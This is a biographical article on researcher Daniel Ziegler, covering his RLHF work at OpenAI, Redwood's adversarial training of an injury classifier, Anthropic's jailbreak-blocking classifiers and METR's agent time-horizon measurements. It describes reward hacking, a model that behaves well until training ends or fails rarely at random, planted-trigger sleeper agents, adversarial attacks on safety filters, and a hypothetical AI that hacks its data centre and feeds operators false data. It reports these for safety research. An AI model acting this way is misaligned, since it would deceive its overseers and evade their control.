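# Daniel Ziegler: research at OpenAI, Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic, and the Right to Warn letter

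## OpenAI, 2018 to 2021: training language models on human preferences

Daniel M. Ziegler is a machine learning engineer and AI safety researcher. He studied at MIT, where he worked on formal verification (proving mathematically that a program meets its specification), and started a machine learning PhD at Stanford, which he left after two weeks. According to METR's staff page *Daniel Ziegler*, he then spent three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, before leading research on AI agents at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He has also worked at the AI company Anthropic, and dblp's bibliography of his papers, *Daniel M. Ziegler*, lists work from 2024 and 2025 with Anthropic researchers. In June 2024 he signed the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". His best-known research, from his years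 at OpenAI, is on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned model of human judgments scores highly.

About four months into his job at OpenAI, Ziegler explained his choice of career in *PhD or programming?*, an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He had come to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. At Stanford he found that he knew too little machine learning and, more seriously, had no research plan of his own that he expected to make much difference. As an engineer, he could instead judge which existing team had the best plan and build things for it. He spent six weeks working through about fifty papers on deep reinforcement learning, reimplemented a handful, and got offers from OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research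 Institute. He chose OpenAI's safety team and became its first research engineer. He divided the safety problem into giving a powerful system the right objective and making the system pursue that objective robustly. The team worked mainly on the first part. He thought that any objective people wrote down directly would have loopholes, and that powerful systems would exploit them.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

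A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage. Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a model a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability. They adjust the policy so that its outputs get a higher reward, which is a number. In a video game, the reward can be the score. But nobody has a formula for a good summary, and a person can't grade the millions of outputs that training requires. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, on a modest number of human choices between outputs, then use it to score new ones.

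This idea predates Ziegler's arrival at OpenAI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the true score. A person watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A network learned to predict those picks, and the agent trained on the predicted reward while people continued to make new comparisons. With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on Atari were weaker, and on Qbert, agents trained on human feedback never beat the first level. The most quoted result is a one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour.

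When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the learned reward captured just part of the task. Some Pong agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

These were toy problems. Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris, "We don't actually care about making agents do back flips." The team then moved on to natural language.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2

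*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) took that step. Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon were joint first authors, and Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, was the corresponding author. Five other OpenAI researchers were coauthors.

They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, and gave it four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book in either a "positive and happy" style or a "vividly descriptive" one. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts (from the TL;DR dataset, named after the "too long; didn't read" summaries that posters add) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

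For each prompt, the model produced four outputs, and a labeler working through Scale AI picked the best. The team had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

To build the reward model, the team took a copy of GPT-2 and replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and output y. A softmax function turns the four rewards into a predicted probability that the labeler picks output b:

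P(b) = exp r(x, y_b) / [exp r(x, y_0) + exp r(x, y_1) + exp r(x, y_2) + exp r(x, y_3)]

The training loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the output the labeler picked, averaged over the data. The published formula lacks the minus sign, and minimising it as printed would train the reward model to give low probabilities to the outputs labelers picked. If the four rewards are 2, 1, 0 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. The first output then has probability 7.39/12.11, or 0.61. The loss is 0.49 if the labeler picked that output and 1.49 if the labeler picked the second. In the latter case, training raises the second output's reward and lowers the other three.

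Next the team trained the policy itself, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples outputs, makes those that earn more than expected likelier, and limits how far each update can move the model. The quantity to maximise was the reward model's score with a deduction:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β scales the deduction from the reward. If β is 0.1 and training has made an output 20 times more likely, the deduction is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.30. The deduction is called a KL penalty because its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

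The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. On the style tasks, the penalty was also the only thing keeping the text coherent and on topic, because the labelers judged only style. In a trial run without it, GPT-2 earned reward for strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

Ziegler and colleagues also give the optimal policy under such a penalty, which assigns each output a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r/β). At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.30 multiplies an output's relative probability by about 20. Small errors in the reward model can therefore greatly change the policy's output, which is why the quality of the human labels matters so much.

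The team collected those labels in two ways. In the offline version, it trained the reward model only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. In the online version, it kept sending labelers new outputs from the changing policy and retrained the reward model 19 times during training. The Pong failure of 2017 was a reason to prefer the online version.

### What the labelers rewarded

Fine-tuning worked on the style tasks with relatively few human comparisons. Labelers preferred continuations from models tuned on 5,000 comparisons to those from the untuned model 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Models trained on 20,000 comparisons did about equally well, and collecting the comparisons offline worked as well as collecting them online. Labelers also preferred the sentiment model 77% of the time to one the team had trained against an automatic classifier of product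 reviews, so the human data added something that an off-the-shelf measure of positivity lacked.

Training for summarisation took 60,000 labels. The figures below show how often labelers preferred the online model's summary to each alternative. Each comparison covered 1,024 texts, with three labelers voting on each text.

| Alternative | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
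| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| Offline model, also 60,000 labels | 64% | 65% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summarisation model beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to a rule that copies the first three sentences, so it had probably not mastered summarising. It had learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. The researchers called their models "smart copiers" because they varied where they copied from. On Reddit posts that opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hey", for example, the model almost never began by copying the opening words. Untuned GPT-2 also skipped greetings, so that behaviour can't be attributed to the reward model.

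Copying made the summaries more accurate. The authors checked 30 summaries per dataset by hand and judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. The model trained to imitate human-written summaries had only 8 and 19 accurate summaries; it paraphrased more and often mixed up names or events. The labelers' instructions were to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying. When GPT-2 happened to copy, its output was accurate, so labelers picked it, and training made copying more common.

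That explains the copying, but not why labelers preferred copied text to human-written summaries. Ziegler and his co-authors suggested that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, since looking for a matching sentence is much faster than reading a paraphrase closely. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, said that the models had matched the labelers' preferences, which "did not always match our own".

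The agreement rates fit this account. On Reddit summaries, two authors picked the same output out of four 61% of the time, against 25% for random choice. Two labelers agreed 46% of the time, and an author and a labeler only 38%, so labelers may have shared a standard that the authors didn't. (These figures come from the paper's appendix; the main text gives 46% as the agreement between labelers and authors.) The evidence is only suggestive given the margins of error, which are five points for the author–labeler figure. On the sentiment task the order was reversed, with 38% agreement between labelers and 44% between authors and labelers.

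The reward model predicted the labelers' judgments well enough, but those judgments differed from what the people who had hired them wanted. Improving the reward model's fit would not have fixed this. Reward hacking means that a model scores well on the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted, and the term would be a little misleading here if it suggested that the model had found a flaw in the reward model.

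### A reversed sign, and the case for batches

The paper's most retold episode is a bug that someone on the team introduced while reorganising the code. It reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of R normally turns the KL penalty into a bonus for departing from natural language, and the model drifts into gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled for that term. In effect the model was maximising −r − β log(π/ρ), so it was trained towards the worst possible score from the reward model while the penalty still pushed it towards fluent English.

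The labelers' instructions for the sentiment task said to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. Because a bug had reversed the sign of the reward, the model learned to write such text fluently, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They proposed letting labelers halt a run that was going badly wrong, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line.

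The episode is a single anecdote and caused no harm outside the lab, but it shows a risk in preference training that a successful run wouldn't reveal. Training a model to avoid what people consider bad requires a detailed account of it, and changing one sign trains the model to produce it instead.

Most of the authors' other lessons were less striking but probably more useful. They tried and failed to have the reward model and the policy share one network, which overfit because there were only 60,000 labels compared with two million training episodes. They also found that choosing the best of four flawed summaries requires labelers to weigh accuracy, coverage and grammar against each other, which honest people do differently. They thought that asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, might work better.

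They most regretted collecting data online. It had produced better summaries, though they acknowledged that the difference might be noise. But it combined labeling, reward model training and policy training in one running system, so a bug in any part stopped everything. And by the time Scale AI identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers had already been used to train the reward model. They recommended instead collecting a batch of comparisons, training the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, and then collecting the next batch from the new policy. This keeps most of the benefit of fresh data and leaves time to check it.

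### The later OpenAI papers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) followed that advice in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Ziegler was one of four authors whose order the team randomised, so his position in the list doesn't show how much he contributed. The team worked in batches and took over managing the labelers, with training, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On one set of two-way comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Chance agreement on two-way comparisons is 50%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, which came from four-way comparisons.

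The models were larger, up to 6.7 billion parameters, and they started from a version already trained on Reddit summaries. Measured by shared word pairs, the largest one copied slightly less after preference training (46%) than before it (49%), whereas in 2019 preference training had consistently increased copying. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size without that training. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length. That is far below the 96% of 2019 but much better evidence, because the labelers now had roughly the same idea of a good summary as the researchers.

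The new labelers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts, which supports the view that the 2019 labelers had been taking a shortcut. On news articles, however, they still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summary. When the researchers reviewed the cases of strongest preference, they mostly agreed with the labelers. The "human-written" summaries were highlights from the news sites, and many left out a key point or added facts that the article didn't contain, so some of what had looked like bad labeling in 2019 was due to poor reference summaries.

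Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing a policy too hard against a reward model by training a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. Summaries improved at first, then got worse while the predicted score kept rising. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labelers' preferences. This is reward hacking in the strict sense, and Ziegler returned to models that exploit their reward models in experiments after 2023. Collecting the better data took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and fine-tuning the larger model took about 320 GPU-days.

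Ziegler also worked on GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, has 31 authors, and its statement of contributions lists him among seven who built the large-scale models and the infrastructure for training them. He was also one of 19 authors of a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with its size and training.

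His last OpenAI paper, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021), addressed a worry he had described in the 2018 interview. Comparisons only work if a person can tell which output is better, and for many tasks that takes too long or too much expertise. One proposal, Christiano's amplification, was to break a hard question into a tree of smaller ones, each easy enough for someone to handle in ten minutes. The researchers tried a simple version on novels. GPT-3 summarised short sections, then repeatedly summarised the summaries until it had one for the whole book. At each level, a labeler who had not read the book compared two outputs against the section or summaries they were based on. The researchers estimated that having people read entire books would have cost more than fifty times as much per data point. Wu and Ouyang led the project, and Ziegler worked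 on it full-time for most of its length.

The results were respectable, but on average the summaries were well below human quality. On popular books from 2020, which the model had not seen, just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7. Many read like lists of events. Errors compounded at higher levels of the tree, and some came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand for a dance, but the model, working from that passage alone, reported a marriage proposal. More training at the upper levels didn't help, and the final full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks can be done well when split up this way.

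In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to GPT-3, using comparisons of the model's answers to customers' requests, and called the result InstructGPT. They credited the technique to the 2017 paper on games and robots and the 2020 paper on summaries. Ziegler had left OpenAI by then and was not an author, so his link to InstructGPT is through the earlier papers. OpenAI used the same kind of training for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

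## Redwood Research, 2021 to 2023: adversarial training against rare failures

At OpenAI, Ziegler had worked mostly on how people can judge a model's outputs well enough to train it. At Redwood Research he led the adversarial training team, which worked on how to keep a model from failing catastrophically even once. He explained how the two problems fit together in an August 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. He credited the distinction between them to Paul Christiano, his former colleague at OpenAI, who had also proposed the Redwood project.

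### Why good behaviour in training is not enough

Even if overseers could score every output correctly, doing so would probably require a lot of resources, perhaps many people or many runs of an AI system. They could do this during training but not for every action after deployment, when the model would have to get things right by itself. Ziegler thought that a sufficiently intelligent system with any influence on the world could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a small number of actions.

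He described two ways in which a model with bad aims could pass training and fail later. It could behave well until it saw a clear sign that training was over. Or, if it couldn't tell training from deployment, it could fail at random and very rarely. A model that fails on one output in a million, whether deliberately or by mistake, has about a 90% chance of getting through 100,000 test outputs without a failure, but would fail about 100 times over 100 million outputs in deployment.

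Filan suggested that a model could also steer the world into a situation it had never seen in training, and fail there. Ziegler agreed this was plausible, but he would count the steering itself as the failure, and he thought the overseers were responsible for detecting it.

Adversarial training is a standard way to make models fail less. Researchers look for inputs that cause a model to fail, called adversarial examples, and train the model on them. Most academic work had studied image classifiers and limited the attacker to changes too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, Ziegler, Seraphina Nix and colleagues let attackers write any text they liked. They defined high-stakes reliability as avoiding even one catastrophic failure in deployment while still doing the intended task well.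 Without the second condition, a filter that rejected everything would count as reliable.

Nobody can measure a failure rate of nearly zero directly, so the team used two substitutes. One was the failure rate on test data, and the other was the time people needed to construct a new failure. Ziegler told Filan that these corresponded very loosely to the model that fails at random and the model that waits for a sign. (Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiments later tested adversarial training on models with a planted trigger, with discouraging results.)

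### A story generator that must not injure anyone

The team chose a task simple enough for small models and for labelers without special training. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. The fourth sentence counted as a "catastrophe" if it introduced a new injury to a person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Injuries included anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

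The team trained a separate classifier, with 304 million parameters, to estimate the probability that a sentence added an injury, rather than retraining the generator to avoid injuries. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. A catastrophic failure was therefore a false negative, a sentence that added an injury but that the classifier passed as safe.

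The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labeled examples. Injuries are rare in ordinary text, so the team used simple rules to select passages, such as looking for "sliced" near "sword" but not near "bread". This raised the share of injurious passages to 10%. Early on, the team mistakenly trained the generator on only the first part of an alphabetical archive, so its training data included a great deal of fan fiction about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Ziegler acknowledged to Filan that this might have made the test cover too narrow a range of injuries.

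Three rounds of attacks followed, and after each one the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far:

- Contractors wrote passages by hand. They could see the classifier's score and could submit a passage if it described an injury but scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 labeled examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. After labeling, this added 12,514 examples, of which 21% were in fact injurious.
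- Contractors edited existing injurious passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested plausible replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

To make the comparison fair, the team removed an equal number of ordinary examples each time, so every classifier trained on the same amount of data.

People had to label all of this because a program can change words until a classifier's score falls, but it can't check whether the new sentence still describes an injury. If another model could check this reliably, the team should have used it as the classifier. The researchers tried to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it when two classifiers disagreed about its text. It often produced harmless sentences that one classifier had wrongly flagged, and its examples were not very varied.

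Ziegler defended choosing a task that only people could judge. He expected that the catastrophes that matter would also lack a formal definition, and that researchers with an automatic checker might come to rely on using it far more often than they could in reality.

### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more injuries but also discards more harmless sentences, which could make the stories worse. To measure this effect, contractors compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones and chose the better. The score was the share of comparisons that the filtered continuations won, with ties counting as half a win, so 50% meant no loss of quality. For each classifier, the team used the lowest threshold at which it could be fairly confident that the score stayed above 48%.

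The thresholds came out at about 0.2%, so the system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave a higher chance than that of adding an injury. This removed about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the filtered text still scored between 49.2% and 49.6% in a direct test on 5,000 prompts.

This was a pleasant surprise, but the result depended on the task. Many different sentences can continue a story about equally well, so discarding some does little harm. Filan contrasted this with the game of Go, where few moves are good. Ziegler agreed and guessed that such a strict filter would noticeably hurt performance on a task like that.

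### What improved and what did not

The table compares the baseline classifier with the one trained on all three kinds of attack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a contractor to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
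| Misses among 2,447 injurious sentences in ordinary samples | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of filtered outputs with an injury | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) |
| Share of harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. Later classifiers also caught most of the attacks written against earlier ones. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on its predecessors, which suggests that training introduced few new weaknesses.

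Adversarial training produced no measurable gain on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new samples and had two people label each one. The labelers found injuries in 2,447 samples, and the baseline and final classifiers each missed two of these, a false negative rate of 0.08%. With so few misses, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.01% to 0.3%. Halving the true rate would have reduced the expected number of misses only from two to one, so the test could not show whether adversarial training had done that or had made the rate somewhat worse.

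Each classifier missed two sentences, so the apparent drop from 0.0030% to 0.0022% comes from how the team weighted them and does not show an improvement either. After a violent scene, the system may have to draw many continuations before the classifier accepts one, and each draw is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. The team therefore gave more weight to prompts whose continuations the classifier usually rejected. This weighting is right for estimating how often the whole system fails, but with only two misses the estimate depends heavily on which prompts the missed sentences followed. Ziegler and colleagues warned that even their wide intervals were probably too narrow.

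Most of the improvement came from filtering with an ordinary classifier set to a very cautious threshold, on a task where caution had little downside. About 2.4% of unfiltered samples contained an injury. The baseline classifier, without any adversarial training, cut that to about 0.003%, roughly an 800-fold reduction. With adversarial training, the figure was about 0.002%.

### How the verdict changed

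Redwood announced the results in an upbeat post in May 2022. The team presented the work as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing some other goal. It also estimated that finding a failure with the tool took about a thousandth of the effort of finding one by labeling random samples.

One reader soon asked whether the project had worked at all, since he had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and saw a doubling. Another pointed out that contractors working without the tool would also beat random sampling. The team then ran that comparison, which produced the 20- and 44-minute figures. Contractors with the tool were 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as those without it.

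In August, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing". In September he published *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) under his forum name, dmz. He wrote that the tone of the May post had been too positive and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression of what it had achieved. The team had originally aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short.

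The post described a new failure of the final classifier, which Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, found after attacking it for about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool. In his example, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and some nonsense about patrol vehicles follows. The injury was unmistakable, but the classifier put the chance of one at 0.10%, low enough to pass. Contractors had needed only 26 minutes on average to find a failure, but most of their examples were ambiguous. In one, a character's remark merely implies that her companion cut someone's throat the day before. Labelers disagreed on 10% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones.

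Ziegler gave three main explanations:

- The contractors' instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they naturally moved towards borderline cases. The classifier had little chance to learn from blatant ones.
- The team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. Contractors could therefore reuse a few simple tricks. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise text that looked like an attack, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.
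- The task made it easy to fail through incompetence. A small model that doesn't understand a sentence can miss an injury however it has learned to behave, and a larger model would fix many such errors without teaching anyone much about alignment.

The suspicion about attack-like text is the most damaging to the headline result, because contractors used the same kinds of attack to train the classifier and to test it. The doubling in attack time is good evidence that the classifier resists those attacks, but little evidence of how it would fare against a different attacker. The paper already contained a hint of this. When the researchers tried the tool themselves, they found more blatant failures than the contractors had, partly because they used different strategies.

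For future work, Ziegler wanted tasks in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. His example was an AI that hacks the data centre it runs in and feeds false data to its operators. No system does that by accident, and one with the right incentives could avoid it by not trying. He had also told Filan that he wished the team had tested against a narrow definition of injury and trained against a wider one, to leave a safety margin.

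He didn't think the project had shown that adversarial training fails, either. Poor choices in the training process could explain the results. He took them as evidence that nobody should expect robustness to be easy in a hard setting, but as weak evidence about what a better-run project could achieve on a more tractable task. That seems a fair reading, though it also means that several months of work did little to answer the central question.

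### Replies and later criticism

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, tried Thomas's example on GPT-3. It missed the injury when he simply asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but found it when he prompted it to go through the text step by step. Thomas replied that a different model's success was unsurprising, because he had built the example to fool Redwood's classifier. He thought the important question was how easily someone with the same tools could find a failure in a given model. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed until it reasoned step by step, and he agreed that it would be interesting to see how hard such a classifier was to attack. One example can't show that, but it does fit Ziegler's view that many of the failures came from small models not understanding what they read.

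Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, later praised the September post for admitting an overstatement. He thought the project had been reasonable to attempt and that Redwood hadn't made a similar error since. Ziegler had thanked Habryka for detailed feedback on the post, so he wasn't a completely detached reviewer.

Critics judged the project more harshly in a long critique of Redwood posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023. They argued that the failure was predictable. Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers against barely visible changes, and the best defences on a standard benchmark still got fewer than half of the attacked images right. Redwood had chosen a harder version of the problem, with unrestricted attacks, and had brought no major new idea to it. The critics thought that a more thorough literature review and more conversations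 with specialists would have saved time and money.

Thomas answered that the team had reviewed the literature and consulted experts at the start. He accepted that the team had made important mistakes, but not that it had misunderstood the field. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, defended the choice of problem, arguing that almost any ambitious project that fails looks doomed in hindsight. But he faulted the execution, saying Redwood should have begun with the simplest case of unrestricted attacks rather than combining such attacks with a catastrophe that only humans could recognise.

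The team had moved in that direction after the paper. Ziegler's September post described new experiments on simple tasks that a program could check, which would produce results much faster. According to Steinhardt, this work went on for several months with less progress than the team wanted, and Redwood then dropped it. He thought the team could have reached that decision in one or two months. He attributed some of the delay to unfamiliarity with the literature, so the critics were partly right on this narrower point.

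Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the paper and one of Redwood's leaders, was blunter in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a later conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. He said the project had gone "kind of surprisingly badly" and had little impact. He wished Redwood had started with a one-month project, on the assumption that its first paper of this type would be poor. He attributed the tone of the May announcement to pressure to look strong and competent while Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff, and said it was a mistake to give in to that pressure.

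### Classifier filters on deployed models

AI companies now use filters with the same basic design: a separate classifier checks text and blocks what it flags as dangerous. Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, mainly to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers guard against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is and isn't allowed, whereas Redwood relied on human labels.

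In *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic reports that the original system cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many dangerous questions. The system added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham and 28 co-authors described its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026). A check that uses little computation now screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to computation, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. In more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The conference version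 of the paper describes a related system that refused 0.036% of real traffic. In over 560,000 test queries, no attack on that system got full answers to all eight target questions. These counts don't show how often either system would fail against the next attacker, who may try something new, as Thomas did with Redwood's classifier.

The biggest practical difference between Anthropic's filters and Redwood's is how often they block harmless text. Redwood's filter discarded a quarter of harmless sentences, which was acceptable because the generator simply wrote another, whereas a customer whose harmless question is blocked gets no answer. The purpose differs too, since Anthropic's filters mainly stop people from misusing a model, while Ziegler's team wanted practice at stopping a model that might itself cause harm. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez, an Anthropic researcher, whether Redwood's paper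 had helped with the Constitutional Classifiers, and Perez told him that it hadn't had much influence.

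## METR and Anthropic, from 2023: measuring agents and testing models for hidden misbehaviour

In his 2022 post on the injury classifier, Ziegler called for experiments on failures that only a capable model could cause. His next two employers both tested the most capable models available. At METR he led the research on agents, which are language models connected to tools so they can work through a task in many steps. METR now lists him as former staff. In an October 2024 forum comment, posting as dmz, he wrote that he worked on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and had helped update its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's published commitments on testing and safeguards as its models grow more capable.

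Public records don't establish when he joined Anthropic or whether he still worked there in late 2026. He co-wrote an Anthropic paper in January 2024, but so did Shlegeris and Greenblatt of Redwood, so his authorship doesn't prove he was on Anthropic's staff. His latest paper on CSAuthors.net, a database of computer science authors, is from November 2025, and he has no known papers from 2026.

### Measuring agents in human hours

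Benchmark scores are hard to interpret, because 60% on one test and 30% on another give little indication of what work a model could do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a common unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (first titled "Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks"). An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Ziegler is one of 26 authors. According to a footnote, his employer is Anthropic but he did the work at METR. His part in it is not known.

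The researchers assembled 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are eight-hour problems in machine learning research. Professionals with about five years' experience on average made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, though for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

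P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is one half. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than for 50%. If the factor is five, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86. An agent with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes then has an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

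The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, the model Ziegler had fine-tuned in 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Across 12 leading models, it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The researchers also read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures, the model got stuck repeating an action that didn't work. The later o1 did this in 2 of 32, but gave up too early in 16.

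The tasks used to measure the horizon are self-contained, and a program scores the results, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any two-hour job. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved about as fast on them as on less messy ones.

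The time a task takes also depends on who does it. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

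Later reanalyses support the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR counts only successful human attempts, although nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, and including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

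The measurements are least reliable for long tasks. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. By May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites The Information and gives a horizon of about a working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If o3's 110-minute horizon had grown at the 2025 paper's rate, it would have reached about 13 hours. Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of this acceleration, since o3 was already above their trend line.

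The November update also included tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Ziegler's team at OpenAI had used human comparisons because so much other work can't be checked this way.

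### The comment on Anthropic's testing

Ziegler's comment concerned the October 2024 version of Anthropic's RSP, which listed capabilities that would require the company to adopt stronger safeguards, known as the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. One was significantly helping people with only a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeding up AI progress. The policy also set a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

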